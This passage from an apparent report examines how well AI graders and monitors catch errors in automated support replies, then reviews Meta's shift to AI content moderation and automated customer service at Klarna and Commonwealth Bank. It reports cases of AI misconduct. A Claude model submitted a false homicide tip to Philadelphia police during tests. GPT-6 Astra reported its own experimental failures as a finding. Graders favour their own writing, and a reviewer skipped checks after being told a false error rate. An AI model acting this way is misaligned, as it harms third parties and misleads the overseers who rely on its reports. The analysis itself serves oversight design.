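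A monitor can check every output only if its log includes them all. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It came across them later, in August, while collecting records for the evaluation group METR, and they included an incident from January. The desk can look for similar gaps by comparing the number of replies graded each day with the number its chat and email systems sent.

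### How far graders agree with experts

Graders do well on narrow questions when given the source text. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a grader built on the older model GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 support cases. Both judged whether a summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and stayed true to the conversation. An expert auditor set the correct answers, and the annotators' verdict was the majority over three passes. The grader still beat the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

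*Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. On 1,994 items, kappa was 0.80 between people and 0.75 to 0.81 between people and many of the models.

Agreement can be much lower on a deployed system. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares marks from GPT-5.4 and human raters, on a scale from 0 to 2, for an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. On whether answers kept to the retrieved text, the averages were close, at 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for people, but the two often disagreed about individual answers, and kappa was only 0.40. On correctness, kappa was 0.14 and GPT-5.4 gave higher marks, averaging 1.44 against 1.24. This is possibly because it was given only the passages the assistant had retrieved, and an answer can faithfully follow the wrong passage.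 A desk might use the marks for keeping to the text to track its totals, but it couldn't use either set of marks to decide which customers to write to.

How closely a grader's scores for summary quality match human ratings depends on which humans gave the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five paid online workers had all rated. One grader's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the online workers'. Making the grader 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A vendor's claim that its grader "agrees with humans" therefore means little until the vendor says which humans. A desk should calibrate its grader on samples marked by people who know the returns policy.

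Experts don't always agree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), experts' agreement on whether a summary was consistent with its source was 0.80, and the best model's agreement with them was 0.73. On relevance, the experts' agreement was only 0.40. The models also sometimes gave the same text different scores on different runs, though less often than two people differed.

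A badly worded standard can make a grader's scores misleading. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two graders on 320 summaries. Their agreement with experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but below zero, or worse than chance, on fluency. The fluency standard prohibited formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, so the graders may have marked them all down for something the experts ignored.

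Even good graders make too many mistakes for a desk whose replies are rarely wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared models with an annotator who checked 492 sentences from summaries against their sources. The most accurate model disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest on up to 29%. A grader that misjudged 10% of the desk's million monthly replies would make 100,000 mistakes, five times the 20,000 errors in those replies.

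### Grading one's own work

A model may also grade text like its own too generously. According to Ghanem, Panickssery and colleagues found that models used as graders recognise and favour their own writing. A more capable grader may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce the preference and could make it worse.

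The effect isn't always large. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models only slightly favoured stories written by models from their own family. But stories have no correct answer, unlike a reply about a return window, and a comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains why this difference could matter. To mark an answer, a grader in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so a grader will often approve a mistake that it would have made.

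If the preference is constant, it raises the desk's quality score but doesn't hide changes in quality. It causes more trouble when the shop switches models, because a new model from the grader's family may score higher for that reason alone. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) avoided this by using a grader that wasn't among the models it compared.

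### Shared blind spots

Suppose the desk's classifier and its monitor each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors (20% × 20%) get past both. But the errors that the classifier misses may be harder for the monitor to catch. If the monitor catches only 40% of those, 12% of all errors (20% × 60%) get past both.

| | Independent checks | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies a month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
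| Missed by the classifier | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of those the monitor catches | 80% | 40% |
| Missed by both | 800 | 2,400 |

Ghanem gives the general formula, which is based on Eckhardt and Lee's work on software faults:

share missed by both = (classifier's miss rate × monitor's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same errors are hard for both checks to catch. Suppose 15% of the desk's errors come from an outdated policy article that both checks use as their source. Each check misses 87% of these errors and 8% of the others, so each still catches about 80% overall. Together they miss about 12% of all errors, three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Testing the monitor on all errors would show its 80% catch rate but not this overlap.

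The desk therefore has to test the monitor on errors that the classifier passed. To find 50 of them through audits, it would have to read about 12,500 unflagged replies. Planting 250 errors and keeping the 50 or so that the classifier passes takes much less work, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

Buying the grader from another vendor only partly helps, because vendors train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Human programmers make overlapping errors too. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. A check that works differently is more likely to be independent. The monitor could read the policy from the shop's legal department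 instead of the help article, and ordinary code could recalculate each refund.

With these figures, the desk shouldn't pay someone to read everything the monitor flags. If the monitor wrongly flags 3% of the sound replies that the classifier passed, it raises about 28,500 false flags a month alongside 1,600 real ones. Correcting a wrong reply after it has been sent saves less than correcting it before, say $9 instead of $18. The average flag is then worth 48 cents and costs a dollar to read. If the classifier and the monitor were independent checks, the average flag would be worth 91 cents, still less than it costs to read. The desk should read the flags that concern injury, leaked records or large sums, and only count the rest.

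### What a grader is told about the drafts

In an October 2026 experiment, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 short briefs on company accounts, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure. The model could look up the nine underlying lines in the companies' filings before passing a brief to the client.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it looked something up for every brief and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, a tenth of the true rate, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs. A wrong figure reached the client in nine of the 12 briefs that had one, or 22.5% of all the briefs.

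The reviewer was following its instructions, under which a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error lost 600. At an error rate of 3%, a full check would therefore take longer than the 18 minutes it could be expected to save. By the same figures, trusting the false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. A grader given no such figures might behave differently, and Lijo tested only one model.

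Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Seven of the 12 wrong figures passed review.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure (20 out of 20 times across all versions). So the remedy is to control the grader's actions rather than its estimate of the replies' accuracy. The desk can leave past accuracy out of the grader's instructions, require it to look up the order and the policy for every reply, and have software reject any verdict made without both lookups.

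Lijo also compared using a cheaper model with review to using the stronger model alone. Neither approach let an error through in 20 sets of filings, but the cheaper model with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Before buying a monitor, a deployer should check whether a better writing model would cost less.

### Setting the alerts

A monitor can detect a change in the error rate far sooner than a small audit can, even though it misjudges many replies. Suppose it grades everything the desk's model writes, including drafts that the classifier held, and catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 3% of sound replies. It normally flags 4.5% of replies. If a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 2.8%, it flags 5.2%. With the same margins as in the audit example, the desk needs about 9,300 graded replies to detect the change, which takes less than seven hours. The audit of 1,000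 replies a month takes 80 days, and an audit of 10,000 a month, which costs as much as the monitor, takes 8 days.

This works only for faults that the grader can recognise. If an outdated policy article has misled both models, the share of outputs flagged may not change, and the desk will have to learn of the fault from human audits or complaints. The desk should therefore use counts of complaints by subject as a separate alert.

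As with audits, watching each subject separately finds faults concentrated in one subject sooner but raises more false alarms. If the desk checks 20 subjects every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it gets about one false alarm a day. If it raises an alarm only when the share of a subject's replies flagged is three standard errors above normal, it gets about one every five weeks. For returns questions, which make up 5% of replies, that limit is about 6.1% of a day's returns replies. A fault that made 18% of returns replies wrong would push the share flagged to about 17%.

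A jump in flags may also come from the monitor. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. The desk should read a few dozen flagged replies before concluding that the model that wrote them is at fault. It should also keep the monitor's version fixed and, when it has to change, run the old and new versions side by side for a week. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the desk should also retest the monitor whenever it adopts a new writing model.

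Totals don't help with a single harmful action. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form to say that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

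Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, though, the spam filter kept the tip from detectives, so they would never have complained about it. One form among many test tasks wouldn't noticeably change an error rate either. An alert whenever a model submitted a form to a public authority could have detected the submission the same day. Blocking the form before submission would have been better still, since nobody can be sure of recalling it.

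### Who stops the system

An alert helps little if the person who receives it must find an engineer before anything can change. The desk could set rules like these in advance (the limits are illustrative).

| Alert | What software does at once | What the supervisor on duty does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that could injure someone or that leaks a record | Holds further replies on that subject | Contacts the customer | 15 minutes |
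| Flags on a subject pass the limit | Picks 30 flagged replies at random | Reads them and, if 20 or more are wrong, restores the previous instructions or model | 1 hour |
| A third refund to one account in a day | Blocks further refunds to it | Reads the account's history | 4 hours |
| Complaints about a subject double in a day | Collects the replies behind them | Reads ten of them | 4 hours |
| The monitor has graded fewer than 99% of replies | Alerts an engineer | Doubles the human audit until the monitor recovers | 1 day |

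Software can pause a subject on its own, because a pause is easy to undo, but only a person should restart it. Ghanem leaves the final authority to halt with people because a single fault may have compromised every automated check. Someone has to hold that authority at night and on weekends too. The returns fault costs the shop about $220 an hour in extra errors, so leaving it from Friday evening until Monday morning costs about $14,000.

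Restoring the previous version should usually come first, since it takes minutes and costs almost nothing. It won't help if the fault comes from outside, such as a wrong date in the order database. The supervisor then has to return replies on that subject to human review. For returns questions, this means about 1,700 replies a day, or 56 hours of reading, which would occupy seven people. A desk that has gone from 200 reviewers to 15 can do this for one subject, or perhaps two, but not for all. If a fault affects every subject, the desk has to use an older model or a message telling customers to expect a delay.

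The supervisor should tell the reviewers what the fault is. When 18% of replies about returns are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors saves only 97 cents for each dollar spent on reading. A reviewer who knows to compare every date with the original order might catch 90%, which would save $2.92. Reviewers can stop checking every reply on that subject once somebody has corrected the cause, the share of replies flagged has stayed below its limit for a full day, and auditors have found no more than one error in 60 new replies.

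## What automated content moderation shows

Meta is using language models to replace many of the people who check posts on Facebook and Instagram. It publishes figures on wrongful removals, missed violations and appeals, so outsiders can test some of its claims about the change.

### From reviewers to language models

Platforms first had staff read the posts that users reported, and then added software. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds: limits on how fast an account can post, matching software that detects copies of known violations, and classifiers trained on reviewers' decisions to assess new posts. Many platforms rapidly adopted more automation when the pandemic began in 2020, according to York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

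In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU, excluding advertisements and items for sale. Software made 81% of those removals. Its share ranged from 99% for spam to 11% for violence and incitement. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, studied 439 million decisions by eight large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority.

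Meta's human reviewers were therefore already doing selective review, reading what software sent them and what users reported. Language models are now taking over that work. At the example desk, this would mean replacing the 15 or so people who read flagged replies, not the 200 it would take to read every reply.

In December 2025, Meta reported that a language model was better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). The following March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy such models across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. In one early test, the models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as ruling on appeals from users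 whose accounts had been disabled.

The change is happening sooner than "the next few years". By June, models had replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta was aiming for nine in ten by the end of 2026 for certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The target is a share of tasks, although headlines such as Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presented it as a share of staff. If the remaining tenth of tasks each took five times as long as the others, reviewers would still work 36% of the original hours.

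Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, which is critical of the cuts, says they included people from the teams that handle platform safety. The 8,000 is not a count of moderators. Thousands of moderators work for contractors, and Meta didn't say in March how many of them would go (Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*). The Financial Times reported that the company expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites quality, according to The Decoder.

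### Two ways to count wrongful removals

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. But Meta reported that wrong removals made up less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms in the third quarter of 2025.

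Both figures can be true because one is a share of removals and the other is a share of everything people post. In that quarter Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and about one removal in ten was wrong. So out of 100,000 posts, it removed at most 1,000, and at most about 100 of those by mistake, or 0.1% of all posts.

The smaller figure describes the risk to an ordinary user, who could write 1,000 posts and expect to lose less than one by mistake. The larger figure shows how reliable a removal is, so it is the one to compare with the example desk, where only 35% of the classifier's flags are right. People produce hundreds of billions of posts on the two platforms each quarter, so wrongly removing even 0.1% of them would mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

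An overall average can also hide poor results on difficult rules. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's EU removals in early 2025. If spam had the same share worldwide and 98% of spam removals were correct, an overall average of 91% would mean that only 85% of the other removals were correct.

On Instagram, precision rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92%, so the share of removals that were wrong fell by more than a third. Language models may explain part of the improvement. But a platform can also raise precision by leaving doubtful posts up, and in January 2025 Meta had announced steps to allow more speech. If Meta were simply removing less, users should be seeing more forbidden content. Meta's estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to such content, were steady in most areas. If those estimates are sound, they make this explanation less likely.

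### Changes in the measurements

In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in the training and workflow of the reviewers who label the sampled posts. Similar changes had raised several estimates in the previous quarter.

The rate is so small that reviewers only had to change their verdict on about 35 views in every 100,000 to shift it this much. If the retrained reviewers are more accurate, the old estimate was about a third too low. A deployer that retrains its auditors can have them relabel an old sample to measure how much of a change in the rate comes from the labelling.

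In the first half of 2026, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta had written in March that it was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so the fall coincides with a change in measurement. If the models that label nudity miss the same images as the models that remove it, the estimate would leave out images that are still on the site.

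The fall may still be real. Over the same two quarters, the estimated prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram, so the new method can't be lowering every estimate. Meta attributes those increases to real-world events and the fall to the models. Both explanations may be right, but outsiders have only Meta's word for them.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" in late 2025. If one removal in ten is normally wrong, doubling the mistakes would make it nearly one in five while the bug lasted. But a two-day bug would add only about 2% to the quarter's mistakes, too little to show in the average.

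### Meta's test and its employees' accounts

Meta's strongest claim for the change is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violations, and find 10% more actual violations. The company gave these figures to the Guardian in November 2026, in reply to employees who had called the change "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces the statement and summarises the employees' accounts.

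The employees said the models miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down legitimate posts. They described "skeleton teams" that had lost much of their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Users now find it harder to reach someone who can fix a mistake, even if they know somebody at Meta.

The 13% is a relative figure, so if human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, the models are wrong in 8.7%. Without the human rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many mistakes remain. Meta's choice of test cases also matters, since a model could do very well on clear violations and poorly on satire. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta sensibly promises to compare each model with its most experienced reviewers and to deploy the model only once it consistently performs better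 than current methods.

Meta's figures and the employees' complaints don't necessarily conflict. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, while the models are wrong in 7.1% of cases in the languages they handle well and 15% in the rest, which make up a fifth of posts. The models would then make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more in the languages they handle poorly. Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the results for each language.

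Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. That could help people whose languages had few reviewers, but the systems may cover a language without handling it well.

The employees can describe failures that an accuracy test wouldn't measure, such as a disbanded team. They can't tell how common wrongful removals are, because they see only the cases that reach them. Some may also be judging the systems that replaced their colleagues. Their accounts are good evidence that mistakes have become harder to correct, but weaker evidence that mistakes have become more common.

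A count of takedowns in the same story has a similar problem. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, and a real increase seems plausible. But more people may have learned of the group and reported to it, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

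### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Appeals let the people affected by a decision look for errors in it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions through a free internal process. On Facebook, both the person who posted something and the person who reported it can appeal. If the platform stands by its decision, the user can go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings aren't binding. The largest platforms must publish moderation data twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

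The table shows appeals against Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, before the main change to language models.

| Rule | Removals | Made by software | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 23% | 17% |
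| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 81% | 9% | 35% |

The cybersecurity row shows that the success rate of appeals is, by itself, a poor measure of how many removals were wrong. Users won 94% of their appeals, but they appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. The share of all removals that were wrong would be about 2.5% if every other removal was correct, and 94% if the appealed removals were typical. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the appeals data can't narrow the range.

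Appeals are a biased sample of removals because people whose posts were removed unfairly have more reason to complain. If about one removal in ten was wrong, as Meta later found worldwide, then 1,000 removals include 100 mistakes. At Facebook's overall appeal and success rates, users appeal 95 of the 1,000 removals and win 33 times. If Meta decides every appeal correctly, users appeal 33% of the mistaken removals but only 7% of the correct ones. The 35% success rate is therefore more than three times the error rate of about 10%.

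By the same arithmetic, appeals found about a third of the mistakes, close to the share human reviewers found in the experiments with planted errors. This estimate is rough because it combines a global figure from late 2025 with EU appeals from earlier that year. People who didn't appeal may not have known they could, or may not have cared enough about a deleted comment. Some appeals may have been wrongly rejected, since the company was judging its own decisions.

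Meta publishes another indicator of accuracy, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for ordinary Facebook content it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any single language, probably because it also covers millions of actions against fake accounts, which nobody appeals. A low rate in one language could mean that the software is accurate or that few users appeal. Meta warns that the rate omits errors that are never reversed and includes some actions that were not errors.

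Appeals are more useful for detecting a sudden change, because the habits that bias them change little from day to day. Meta tracks how many appeals are made against each automated system and how many succeed, and its engineers may investigate when either number looks abnormal. In the example of 1,000 removals, a bug that doubled the mistakes would raise the success rate from 35% to about 52%. The median appeal on Facebook and Instagram took less than an hour to decide, so such a rise could show up the same day.

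### Independent rulings and other platforms

Independent bodies overturn more decisions, but their cases are even less typical. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 rulings by one such body in the year to March 2026. Where its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. They overturned 52% of the removals they reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up.

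Many of the disputes about content left up came from campaign groups that collect hate speech, so they are weak evidence about ordinary posts. They do reveal errors that the people who posted the content would never appeal. When people who had reported ordinary content appealed Facebook's decision to leave it up, Facebook removed something in only about 10% of cases. The Appeals Centre, judging a different and more selective set of cases against Facebook's own rules, disagreed with Facebook 55% of the time.

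In the other 72% of its rulings, the Appeals Centre never received the content and found for the user by default. With these included, platforms lost 88% of its rulings. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from official data that platforms lost 85.5% of all out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, a figure that probably also includes many default rulings. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reports that out-of-court dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

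Most of the default rulings concerned suspended accounts. The Appeals Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. In December 2026 Meta avoided a fine by committing to simplify reporting and appeals in the EU, but wrongful suspensions remain an unsolved problem, as Ströbele Romero writes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026). If appealing becomes easier, the number of appeals will probably rise even if Meta's accuracy stays the same.

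Reversal rates also vary widely between platforms. Maynard finds that TikTok reversed 46.2% of the 15.4 million complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, while YouTube reversed 9.6% of 7 million. These rates don't directly measure the platforms' relative accuracy. YouTube probably receives far more hopeless appeals, which lower its rate, since it suspended users 1.5 million times for filing plainly unfounded complaints. It may also be more reluctant to admit mistakes.

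TikTok removed 112 million pieces of content in the EU over the same six months, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). Even if every successful complaint had restored one of them, TikTok would have restored only about 6%. Facebook's equivalent figure for the first half of the year was 3.3%. These percentages are a better starting point for estimating wrongful removals than 46% and 35%, but they exclude mistakes that nobody appealed.

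### Applying this to generated text

A support desk could copy Meta's stated rule of testing a model against its best reviewers before the model replaces them. Both would judge the same flagged replies, and the desk would compare their results for each language and subject as well as on average. Small improvements are hard to confirm, though. If people are wrong in 10% of cases and the model in 8.7%, the desk needs about 7,900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta can collect that many in every major language, but most desks can't collect that many for every subject.

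Meta's accuracy is a poor predictor of the desk's accuracy. Much of what Facebook removes is spam, and a moderator checks each post against one published set of rules, but many of the desk's checks also depend on the customer's order.

Complaints will also reveal fewer errors at the desk, and most will be wrongful refusals. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may object, but one who is wrongly given a refund will keep the money. Suppose the desk's 4,000 escaped errors are split evenly between wrongful refusals and wrongful refunds. Even if customers contest a third of the wrongful refusals, complaints will reveal only about 670 errors, or 17% of the total, and none of the wrongful refunds. A manager who adjusted the model to reduce complaints would gradually make it too generous.

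The desk can still make refusals easier to contest by quoting the relevant line of the policy in each one and adding a link for asking a person to check. If 35% of the contested refusals were wrong, as with Facebook's removals, and each late correction saved $9, every dollar spent on reading them would save about $3.

Public data on generated text may improve a little. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, which makes it subject to the twice-yearly reporting duty. The duty covers content moderation, so the reports will probably show how often OpenAI blocks or restricts something, not how often ChatGPT gives a wrong answer.

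## What automated customer service shows

Companies that automate customer service publish far less about it than platforms do about moderation. Most of the evidence comes from company announcements, a few labour disputes, and failures big enough to make the news. Still, software has clearly taken over a lot of the work. At T-Tech, 45% of support sessions finish without an operator, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated a larger share in a single month.

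### Klarna's assistant and its human agents

Klarna launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. After one month, the company announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, that they finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

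The figure of 700 agents is the number of conversations converted into staff, not a count of people who left. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 agents gives each about 3,300 a month, or three minutes of working time per conversation. That fits the earlier 11 minutes only if agents handled several chats at once or many of the assistant's conversations were very short. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a vendor's case study, reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,000 to 3,500 by mid-2024, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. By December 2024 it had stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI version of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

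In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had cut too deep and would hire people again for premium support. He said AI was getting more of the customer service work, not less, after many headlines treated the change as the end of the experiment, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Later figures support this. On an earnings call about the third quarter of 2025, he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, as CX Dive reported. By early 2026 the company was still putting the number at more than 850 agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Klarna uses people for VIP service and has tried recruiting on-demand agents from among its customers, but it hasn't gone back to having people answer the easy questions.

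All these numbers come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the first of them. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful, because a customer can get a quick answer and be satisfied with it even if it is wrong. But repeat inquiries could also have fallen because the assistant got easier questions. Suppose 10% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones lead to a repeat inquiry, whoever answers them. If 70% of the human agents' questions are easy, 16% of their questions lead to a repeat inquiry. If 90% of the assistant's questions are easy, 12% do, which is a 25% lower rate even though the assistant is no better than the agents.

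Klarna saved about $1.30 per conversation if the $60 million covers the roughly 20 months since the launch and conversations continued at the first month's rate. If each wrong answer cost $20, as at the example desk, that saving would disappear if the assistant were wrong 6.5 percentage points more often than people.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, has better measurements, from a company that kept its agents. They studied more than 5,000 support agents who got an AI assistant at different times, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. It raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their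 work fell a little.

At the example desk, a 15% gain would cut the cost of a $5 human contact to about $4.35. Full automation at $0.99 would save about $4 per contact before counting errors, which helps explain why companies want to go beyond assisting their agents, even though the evidence that full automation works is weaker.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer phone line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank expected the bot to reduce calls to staff by 2,000 a week, but calls rose instead (The Market Online, *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire*, 2025). Union members said managers offered overtime and had team leaders answer calls (Finance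 Sector Union, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*).

The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had increased and that it still needed the 45 roles, according to Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It apologised and let the staff stay or take voluntary redundancy. The bank also told Information Age that its original decision was wrong.

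The union stood to gain if the bot failed, but the bank's concession supports the union's main claim. Still, the rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot was useless. It may have answered 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by 3,000 for some other reason. The bank could have found out by randomly sending half of the callers to the bot and the rest to people, then counting every contact from each group over the next few weeks.

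The job cuts would look too large even if the forecast had been right. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 333 hours, the work of nine full-time people. To justify cutting 45 jobs, each call would have to take around 50 minutes of staff time. The bank was presumably counting on other savings as well. Still, if it had kept everyone until the measured workload fell, a wrong forecast would have cost it only some extra wages.

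### What "resolved" can mean

The bank could see its calls rising, but a company whose customers give up quietly may think its automation is working well. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a common measure called containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. A customer who closes the chat after three useless answers counts as contained, just like one whose problem is solved.

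Suppose the example shop's software handles 1,000 conversations, with these illustrative results.

| What happened | Conversations | How the shop can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software passed the customer to a person | 200 | Count of transfers |
| Software solved the problem | 600 | Audit of the answer and the order |
| Customer came back within 72 hours | 70 | Repeat contacts |
| Customer came back later | 30 | Repeat contacts over a month, complaints, disputed card payments |
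| Customer believed a wrong answer | 20 | Audit against the returns policy |
| Customer gave up | 80 | Follow-up with a random sample |

The containment rate is 80%, but the software solved only 60% of the problems. Removing customers who came back within 72 hours lowers the rate to 73%, and removing those who came back later lowers it to 70%. An audit for correctness lowers it to 68%. The unsolved problems in the remaining eight points are the hardest to detect, because those customers leave no further trace and probably won't answer a survey. If the shop pays $0.99 for each of the 800 contained conversations, it pays $1.32 per solved problem.

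Repeat contacts are cheap to count, but the shop has to link its channels so that a customer who chats on Monday and phones on Wednesday about the same problem counts as one repeat. Someone who returns with a new question shouldn't count. The shop also has to keep checking for repeats after any deadline the software gave the customer. If the software says that a refund will arrive within ten days, a customer who hasn't received it has no reason to come back within 72 hours.

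A low repeat rate can also mean that customers have given up on contacting the shop. The shop can check by choosing 300 contained conversations at random, looking up what happened to each order, and contacting the customer when the records are unclear. If the true rate is 75% (600 of 800) and the shop can establish every outcome, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

Chatbots resolve some kinds of request far more often than others, which an average doesn't show. In a 2023 Gartner survey that Brinsa cites, chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Current models probably do better, but the gap may well remain, because a billing dispute often needs someone with the authority to reverse a charge. At Gartner's rates, a chatbot that handled 90% returns and cancellations and 10% billing disputes would resolve about 54% of requests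 overall. If billing disputes grew to half of the total, the same chatbot would resolve about 38%.

### Cursor's invented policy

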